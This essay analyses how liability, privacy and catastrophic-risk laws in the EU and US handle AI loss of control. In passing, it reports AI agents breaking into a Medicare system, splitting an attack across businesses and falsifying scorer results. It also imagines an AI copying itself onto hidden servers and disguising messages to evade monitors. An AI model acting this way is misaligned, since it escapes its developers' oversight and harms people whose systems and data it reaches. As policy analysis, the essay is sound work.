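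Suppose a company's delivery robots have a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 million of harm. The company expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages. Better brakes would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance to 4%, bringing the total down to $70,000, so the company buys them. Extra sensors would cost another $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%, but the total would rise to $90,000, so the company doesn't buy them. Without any official having to work them out, these choices also keep the combined cost of injuries and precautions as low as possible.

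That is how strict liability works. Under negligence, a company pays nothing if it took as much care as the court considers reasonable. If the court would require the better brakes, the company still buys them, because they cost less than the damages it would expect to pay without them. But pedestrians bear the remaining 4% risk, so the company has too little reason to limit how many robots it sends out.

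Insurance can preserve these incentives if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge careful firms less. Shavell adds that the main justification for liability has to be prevention rather than compensation, because accident insurance compensates victims more cheaply. By several estimates, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Compensation is an even weaker justification in the case of a takeover, since money paid afterwards would do little for people who had lost control of their future.

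### Rules in advance or claims afterwards

Governments can also regulate firms by telling them what precautions to take before anyone is hurt. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the choice between regulation and liability depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether anyone would sue the firm, what each system costs to run, and whether the firm could pay for the harm.

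Liability often makes sense when a company understands its risks better than the government does. A delivery company knows its robots better than an inspector does, so it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay if it chooses badly. AI companies also know much more about their systems than governments do, but nobody understands the risk of a takeover well, and liability can discourage companies from learning more. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company that tests for a danger and finds it may be creating evidence for a future claimant. The company could also use its tests to show that it was careful, so liability could either discourage testing or encourage it. Ramakrishnan still finds the possible discouragement disturbing, because society depends on developers to discover what their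 systems might do.

Liability also lets each company act on its own opinion of the risk. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the companies most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers. If nine developers hold back a model and the tenth wrongly thinks it is safe, the tenth will release it. A safety rule would apply to all ten, regardless of what they believed.

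A firm will take too little care if it expects to avoid being sued. If a thief uses AI to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI sent an email. Courts can sometimes restore a firm's incentive to be careful by raising damages. If victims trace the harm to the firm in only one case out of four, the court can make it pay four times the harm. But the necessary multiple grows without limit as the chance of a successful claim approaches zero, and eventually no firm could pay it.

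Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle before a court has clarified the law. If Christiano's warning about the next 6 to 18 months is right, a judgment could come too late. A company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit before any judgment, but it will have to guess what the courts will require.

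Liability is cheaper to run than regulation because courts mostly spend money after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect firms every year, including those that would never have hurt anyone. However, only a few companies train the most capable AI systems. Inspecting ten companies at $200 million each would cost $2 billion a year, which is a small price if the risk is anywhere near Christiano's estimates. Rules that delayed useful products could cost far more, and someone who thinks a takeover is practically impossible would see little benefit in return.

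Shavell concludes that society is broadly right to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. A takeover has more in common with the serious hazards, mainly because of one of his four considerations, whether the firm could pay for the harm. But regulation might not work, because officials would have to know which precautions to require, and nobody has yet shown how to control a system much more capable than people. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they also want liability, partly because companies may find it harder to influence many separate courts than a single agency.

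### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it would owe. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $100 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year.

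The company could buy a safety measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk. The measure would save society $50 billion a year in expected harm, five times its cost. It would save the company only $0.5 billion a year, so a company that cared only about money would decline it.

| Yearly amount | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measure | $100 billion | $1 billion |
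| Expected loss with the measure | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $10 billion cost | Gain of $40 billion | Loss of $9.5 billion |

Making the company liable for twice the harm would change nothing, because it can't pay $200 trillion either. A tax based on expected harm could work better, as Shavell notes, because the company would not have to be able to pay for an actual disaster. If the tax equalled the expected harm, the safety measure would cut the company's tax from $100 billion a year to $50 billion, and the company would gladly spend $10 billion on it. But the government would need to know the probability of a disaster, and estimates differ so much that the right tax could be enormous or trivial depending on whom it believed.

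Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a firm can't pay for all the damage it causes. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful enough, and it would then keep its money.

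This is an advantage, but it wouldn't be enough in the earlier example. Even if buying the $10 billion measure guaranteed that a court would find the company careful, the company would save only $1 billion, its whole expected loss. A negligence rule would double what the company was willing to spend on the measure, from $0.5 billion to $1 billion, but society would benefit from spending up to $50 billion.

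The prospect of bankruptcy can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the courts to decide. It will probably go bankrupt if it does nothing, but it might survive if it rushes out a more powerful system and makes a fortune. If that system causes another disaster, the company has little more to lose.

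Executives would lose their own freedom in a takeover, and perhaps their lives, so they have reasons for caution besides money. But those reasons exist without any liability law, and they are weak for an executive who thinks the danger is tiny or expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

### Whether paying for small accidents could prevent large ones

Liability might still reduce the risk of a takeover indirectly. A company that has to pay whenever its agents break into a website has a reason to monitor them better, and better monitoring could also catch an agent attempting something much worse. How much this helps depends on whether the same work prevents both kinds of harm.

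The economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua study a version of this question in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024). In their model, AI products such as self-driving cars can cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties. The products may also carry a risk of harm so extreme that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. But lawmakers can make the company pay more for an ordinary accident than the harm it caused.

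Chen and Hua find that this can improve welfare by discouraging companies from giving products too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research when the research reduces AI's risks in general, but it can't achieve full efficiency when the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

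An alarm that detects unexpected internet use could prevent a break-in at a health website and also stop an AI agent from copying itself elsewhere, so making companies pay more for break-ins gives them a reason to install it. Research on whether a highly capable system is only pretending to share its developers' goals might prevent a takeover without preventing any ordinary accidents. Making companies pay more for ordinary accidents would do little to encourage that research, and might even draw researchers away from it.

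The model was not designed to predict takeovers, and the finding that regulation "can" do better depends on good regulation. But the model is useful for deciding which problems to address through liability and which through regulation. Liability is more promising for the failures of monitoring and containment seen in 2026 than for dangers that appear only once systems are much more capable.

### What a takeover would do to courts and insurers

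The $1 trillion company in the example had to fear losing everything in court, but after a takeover there might be no independent court to hear the case and nobody free to bring it. Even if everyone survived, people who no longer governed themselves could hardly make the AI developer pay, and a judgment would not give them back control. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds almost nothing to the developer's other reasons to avoid a full takeover. Liability can still matter for smaller losses of control that leave the courts working.

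Insurance faces a similar problem. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, because it can expect about ten fires and charge enough to pay for them. It can't do this if all 10,000 would burn on the same day. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue argues for making AI businesses pay for physical harm, but the argument depends on the remaining risk being insurable and "idiosyncratic", meaning that it strikes different people separately. That may be true of the risk from delivery robots, but a takeover would harm every policyholder at once, along with the insurer.

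The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a strict liability law for frontier developers, but warns that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer can absorb. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes commercial insurance for AI catastrophes as something that might become available. For some dangers, such as nuclear accidents, governments cover losses beyond what private insurers can. But Ha-Chi Tran argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that the worst AI harms could exceed the capacity of any single state. Because direct liability works badly for uninsurable risks, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and others have proposed compulsory insurance.

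Courts would still operate during gradual disempowerment, but it would give them almost nothing to decide. Suppose a shipping company replaces a dispatcher with an AI system. Thousands of other companies do the same, and 20 years later people like her have little influence over the economy or the government. If she sued the shipping company, she would struggle to show that it had caused her loss of influence, because she would have lost it even if that one company had kept its staff. The company probably broke no duty to her by buying the software, and courts don't normally award damages for lost bargaining power.

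She couldn't solve this by suing all the companies together, since each may have acted lawfully and given its customers cheaper deliveries. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about damage to elections and public information, which is hard to describe as injuries to particular people. Taxes, or limits on what AI systems may decide, could address the combined effect without anyone having to find a wrongdoer.

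### Why obeying privacy law does not keep AI under control

An AI system could handle all personal data lawfully and still take over. Suppose one designs computer chips, and its developers trained it on physics textbooks, licensed code and simulations. It sells designs to manufacturers and stores their employees' contact details exactly as the law requires. It then uses its earnings to rent servers under other companies' names, copies itself onto them and hides the copies from its developers. Eventually it runs so many factories that no government dares to shut it down.

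A program can break several privacy rules and still pose no threat to human control. Suppose a company sells a program that guesses which of a clinic's patients will miss their appointments. The company built it from medical records it had no right to use, never told the patients, left the records on an unprotected server and sold copies to an insurer. These violations could seriously harm the patients, but the program only produces a number for each patient, and the receptionist can stop it by closing the program.

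A system can therefore meet either requirement, privacy or control, and fail the other. Protecting privacy can still make a takeover somewhat harder. An AI system could more easily blackmail officials or turn groups of people against one another if it had their medical records and private messages. The duty to keep personal data secure also gives companies a reason to fix weak servers. But the law covers only personal data, which does not include, for example, the research methods that Christiano fears someone could steal from AI companies.

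One rule in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to addressing the problem of control. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. This could slow the passive kind of loss of control, since it gives banks and public offices a reason to keep people involved. But the rule has exceptions, including for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament could let software assess everyone's taxes, and the few remaining officials might approve its answers without being able to check them.

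The rule also protects people one at a time. A woman can challenge the refusal of her loan, but she can't use the same right to challenge an AI system that sets interest rates or commands an army, because its decisions aren't about her in particular. Gradual disempowerment could happen largely through decisions that aren't about any particular person.

### How monitoring AI agents can conflict with privacy

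Efforts to keep AI under control can also reduce privacy. To find out whether an agent is misbehaving, a company needs records of what the agent read, wrote and did, and a person or another system has to examine them. If the agent answers a clinic's emails, those records will contain patients' names and symptoms. Investigators may need these details. For example, if the agent sends a file to an unfamiliar address, they may have to see whose file it was and what the patient asked for to tell whether the agent was making a referral or stealing data.

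Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Safety investigators have reason to collect more and keep it longer, because they can't know in advance which records will matter. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, for example, it would have lost the evidence of the Medicare break-in, which its security team took almost two months to document. Those records came from an internal evaluation, which need not involve customer data, but an investigation of an agent working for a clinic could take just as long.

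Dangerous behaviour may also not show up in any one customer's records. If agents working for 1,200 businesses divided up an attack, as OpenAI's agents did in July, each might appear to be making a few odd but harmless requests. The company would have to compare records across all those businesses to see the pattern, and the businesses might reasonably object to combining their customers' information.

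Privacy law allows some monitoring of AI agents. The General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much data to keep, for how long, and who may read it. A clinic might accept a program that scans its agent's activity for signs of hacking, but not an engineer who browses its patients' emails.

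Companies can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring by choosing what they monitor. An alarm for unexpected connections requires data on which agent connected to which address and when, but not a patient's diagnosis. Developers can test agents on invented records. They can also have software scan conversations and keep only the suspicious ones, or remove names before a person reads them. These methods are less reliable against a capable agent that is trying to hide. It might disguise a message to another agent as an ordinary medical note, and a filter that removed the private details could remove the message too.

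Keeping everything also creates dangers. A store of millions of private conversations would attract thieves like those who attacked Medibank, and other people may gain a legal claim to records that a company kept for safety. In May 2025, for example, an American court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

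A company that fears liability may prefer not to have detailed records of what its AI agents did, and it can cite privacy as a respectable reason to delete them. Its customers may welcome the deletion, but it also destroys the evidence that investigators would need after a loss of control. Lawmakers could prevent this by specifying which safety records a developer must keep, for how long, and who may see them.

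## How laws divide AI risks between privacy, liability and catastrophe

Suppose a French clinic uses an AI agent to answer emails, and the agent copies patients' records to an outside server and hides this from the company that developed it. One European law protects the patients' information, another determines whether anyone injured can claim compensation, and a third requires the developer to assess the risk of losing control of its model. If the developer also operates in the United States, up to three state laws on catastrophic risk may apply. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws separately, and each covers only part of what happened.

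### The European laws

The General Data Protection Regulation covers the records because they are about identifiable people. The clinic must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. For the most serious violations, authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Patients can also claim compensation, including for distress. The clinic has the same duties whether a hacker, an employee or an AI agent copied the files.

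A separate law covers people injured by defective products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*.

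Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. But people can't claim for privacy violations, discrimination or purely financial losses alone. A patient whose diagnosis leaks therefore has to rely mainly on data protection law, though she could claim under the directive if a faulty AI system changed the settings on her insulin pump and made her ill.

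The directive would do little about a loss of control. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably protect a developer whose agent escaped from an internal test. The directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions on compensation, but no such convention exists for AI disasters.

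In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue when someone's carelessness with an AI system harmed them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed pressure from industry lobbyists. Companies had lobbied against it, but it is an inference that their lobbying caused the withdrawal.

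The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, comes closest to addressing a takeover. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can show compliance by following the voluntary July 2025 Code of Practice. Uuk and colleagues note that the Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Privacy appears only among the further risks that developers should consider. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these duties, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

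### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

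- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Under this definition, evading control is one way to cause a catastrophe but is not one in itself. If an AI system took over a country's electricity grid and people obeyed it to keep the power on, that would be close to a takeover as Christiano defines it. But it might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 if few people were hurt and little property was lost. Gradual disempowerment would almost certainly not count, because it doesn't happen in a single incident.

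SB 53 mostly requires developers to provide information. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because the 2026 break-ins happened during internal tests, before any release to customers.

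SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks. A developer that followed its framework, reported on time and still caused a disaster would owe nothing under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be 3%, or $1.5 billion.

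New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical", including the words about evading control. The laws differ more in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

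| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
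| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the biggest addition. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company that followed a weak one could pass. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to American securities law, because the state makes companies disclose information but doesn't decide which models are good or bad.

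None of these laws compensates victims. The New York and Illinois laws explicitly provide no private right to sue over violations. But all three leave existing rights to sue intact, so someone hurt in an AI disaster could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### How researchers classify the same risks

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of about 30 governments, sorts risks by how the harm arises. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use of AI. The 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to reliability problems. The January 2025 edition put privacy under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition has no separate privacy section. Liability isn't a category in either edition, because it is a response to harm.

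Classifying loss of control as a malfunction makes it look like a product defect, which liability law handles. The American state laws instead group it with weapons and serious crimes. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) makes it a separate policy area from mental health and consumer protection. The term "systemic risk" can also mislead, because it covers loss of control in the EU's Code but not in the International AI Safety Report.

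### Why lawmakers handle the risks separately

In the EU, these laws are separate partly because they rest on different powers. The EU's treaties give it a specific power to protect personal data and require independent authorities to supervise the rules. The Product Liability Directive relies on the power to keep differences between national laws from distorting the single market, and national courts hear the claims. The AI Act uses both powers, so the treaties made separate laws convenient but didn't require them.

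California and New York chose very different agencies to receive reports about the same risk. California chose the office that prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, although it also has a privacy agency, and New York chose its financial regulator. The laws don't include reasons for these choices. A plausible explanation is that emergency agencies already plan for disasters, and financial regulators are used to supervising a few very large companies. Privacy agencies have had less reason to hire people who can judge whether a model is evading control.

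Lawmakers also gave the laws different stated purposes. The Product Liability Directive exists to compensate individuals, so it applies only after someone has suffered harm. California's legislature wrote that prompt incident reports would let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A report can do this before anyone has a claim for damages. The economic case for preventing disasters that no company could pay for, covered in the previous section, also favours rules that apply before harm occurs.

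Differences in evidence are probably another reason the law separates these risks. A privacy authority can examine the logs of a breached server. Someone suing under the Product Liability Directive normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. For a loss of control that hasn't happened, officials have only experiments and near misses. Uuk and colleagues argue that the evidence for such a risk can look weaker than the evidence for risks with simpler causes even when the danger is comparable, and they want regulators to adjust their expectations to the type of risk. This is a good argument for a separate law, since a court using its ordinary standard of proof would rarely act on a disaster that might happen later. But it doesn't show that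 lawmakers separated the risks for this reason.

Political bargaining shaped many of the details of New York's RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to adopt much of that text but kept several of his own provisions. MultiState notes that the final version kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, and set lower fines than the original proposal.

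Illinois lawmakers changed their AI bill's audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic and others, and added a statement that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously. Ruling out private lawsuits may have helped win the companies' support, but this is an inference. They also had reason to support the bill because it closely resembled rules they already had to follow in California.

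### SB 1047, which combined liability and catastrophe

California's legislature tried to address liability and catastrophe together in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down fully. They would also have had to take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law, to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

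The Attorney General could have sued a developer whose violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. Other people would still have had to sue under existing law, but a statutory duty of care might have helped them prove negligence.

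Critics objected to different parts of the bill. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most enforcement before harm occurred and to rely more on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes. Lawmakers then limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm and dropped a planned state agency. Other critics objected to the liability, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who argued that the bill would unfairly hold developers responsible when someone else misused their models.

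Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Part of his stated complaint, then, was that the bill separated catastrophe too sharply from AI's ordinary uses. Some commentators think industry opposition to liability was the real motive. That is possible, since companies lobbied hard against the bill, but his message did not give liability as a reason.

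Advocacy groups including Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 the following year, as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on catastrophe but dropped its duty of reasonable care and its penalties for causing harm. According to SB 53's opening findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires such care.

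Newsom signed this version, SB 53. That suggests a law on catastrophe is easier to pass if it leaves out liability, but SB 53 also had much lower penalties and drew on recommendations from experts he had appointed. With only one veto and one signature to compare, we can't tell which change mattered most.

### What the separation costs

The Medicare break-in fell largely outside privacy and liability law, and OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it under California's SB 53, which was already in force. Under that law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A harmful incident can also qualify if it results from a catastrophic risk, but the direct damage here was minor.

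The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. An incident can qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. That exception doesn't apply here because ExploitGym tests hacking skill, but the agents' falsifications were small and mainly targeted an automated scorer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attack did not meet the definition, though a state official might have good grounds to disagree.

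Theft is another gap. If someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer would not have to report the theft as such unless it led to death or bodily injury. Christiano worries about this kind of theft, and by the time anyone was hurt, it might be too late to get the model back. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines don't solve the problem.

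By contrast, the incident at the French clinic could require several reports if it happened in 2027, the developer followed the EU's Code, and the agent's deception was serious enough to meet the American definition.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | The clinic | The French data protection authority | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
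| New York RAISE Act | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

Even the American deadlines start at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that SB 315's reporting rules resemble those for data breaches, except that the trigger is a model's behaviour. The clinic's report would focus on whose records leaked, and the developer's on how the agent evaded monitoring. An investigator would need both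 to understand what happened, but the state laws allow but don't require agencies to share reports with other parts of government.

Lawmakers have tried to limit the duplication. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, once the state has approved that rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place to report incidents under several EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation. These measures could reduce paperwork, but they don't make any one authority responsible for investigating a whole incident.

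Separate laws can also keep evidence from victims. All three states exempt critical safety incident reports from public records laws, partly because the details could threaten public safety. Someone hurt by an AI agent can't use a records request to find out what the developer told the state. She might get the same facts by suing the developer, but she would first need enough evidence to start a case. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly solves this by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. The court can also keep trade secrets confidential.

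Legislatures could fix much of this without merging the laws. They could require developers to report any serious break-in by an AI agent, even if nobody was hurt, and require the agency receiving the report to alert the privacy regulator when personal data might be involved. Such a rule would have covered the Medicare break-in, though it would not have helped OpenAI discover it sooner.

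## Attempts to make liability cover loss of control

No court could make a company pay after an AI takeover, so some legal scholars want companies to pay earlier, while the disaster is still a risk. Most of their proposals would need new laws. Since the break-ins of 2026, a nonprofit and two states have sued OpenAI under existing law, and two senators have proposed letting prosecutors charge companies whose agents hack into other people's systems.

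### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

In the Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that negligence claims are too narrow to deal with AI. When a driver hits someone, a court considers whether she was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed to make the trip in such a large car. Similarly, a court would consider whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether the developer should have built the system at all. A developer could follow every accepted practice and still cause a disaster, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to AI developers, as American courts already do to people who blast rock or keep tigers.

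Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has. To account for disasters that would bankrupt the company or close the courts, Weil proposes adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't find enough volunteers, and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that it released a deceptive system, and a more cautious system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk too.

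Suppose releasing an AI agent carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that does $100 trillion of harm, which no insurer would cover. The expected harm is $1 billion. The release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident over which victims successfully sue. Because only one such release in ten leads to an award, a court would have to add $10 billion to each award to make the company face the full $1 billion. In general, the extra damages are *U*/*p*, where *U* is the expected uninsurable harm and *p* is the chance of an accident that leads to a successful claim.

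The company can then compare a precaution's cost with its expected savings. If better monitoring costs $300 million and halves both risks, the extra damages for each accident stay at $10 billion, but the company expects to pay them half as often. Its expected bill falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so it buys the monitoring.

A court may not be able to collect much more than $10 billion. In the AXRP podcast interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at about that figure, though he used a ceiling of $1 trillion in his own paper. He would start with a low ceiling and raise it for a company that proved it could insure itself for more.

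The proposal also needs many small accidents for every catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 of them, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but with only ten, they can cover one ten times as large. If the biggest insurable loss is $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. The example above works only because it assumes 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe. If a system's first serious failure could be an attempt to take over, there might be no earlier accident to sue over.

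### Guessing the risk and hiding the warnings

A jury would have to estimate a risk about which experts disagree enormously. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. If the company's expert persuades the jury that the chance of extinction was 1 in 100 million, the expected harm falls to $1.8 billion.

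Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate. As long as they don't err consistently in one direction, companies will expect to pay about the right amount. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after listening to rival experts. They would have to estimate only what this developer should have believed about this system when it released it, not the chance that AI will ever end humanity, and the way the system failed would be evidence about that belief.

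This is a good answer to random error, but it is much less convincing if whole juries share a mistaken view of the risk. There is no record of past takeovers to check their views against. The worried and sceptical forecasters spent weeks discussing their differences, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. Courts can award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, though a legislature could change that rule. The Constitution also limits how far the award can exceed the compensation, and a legislature can't change that limit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who aren't parties to the case, which would include nearly everyone affected by a takeover.

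A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. Suppose it installs a filter that halves the chance of an accident but leaves the $1 billion of uninsurable harm unchanged. The court should then double the extra damages from $10 billion to $20 billion, which would leave the company no better off. But if the court overlooks the filter's effect and still charges $10 billion, the company's expected bill for the release falls by $500 million because it has made the danger harder to see. Christiano worries about a similar problem in training, where penalties for visible cheating can teach a model to cheat less visibly.

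Weil accepts that this could happen. He would impose most of the extra damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. An agent that hid its actions from its developer would therefore cost the company far more in damages than a chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, even if both did the same harm. That is sensible, but courts would have to know which precautions help prevent both small accidents and catastrophes, and even researchers often don't know that.

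Weil also lists problems that his proposal would not solve. Companies would still do too little alignment research, because their rivals would benefit from the results without paying for them. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws. Governments are generally immune from such lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain a state that built its own AI system. He would allow safety regulations as well, provided they didn't stop people from suing.

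### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when power companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act capped liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry could get. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all the other reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

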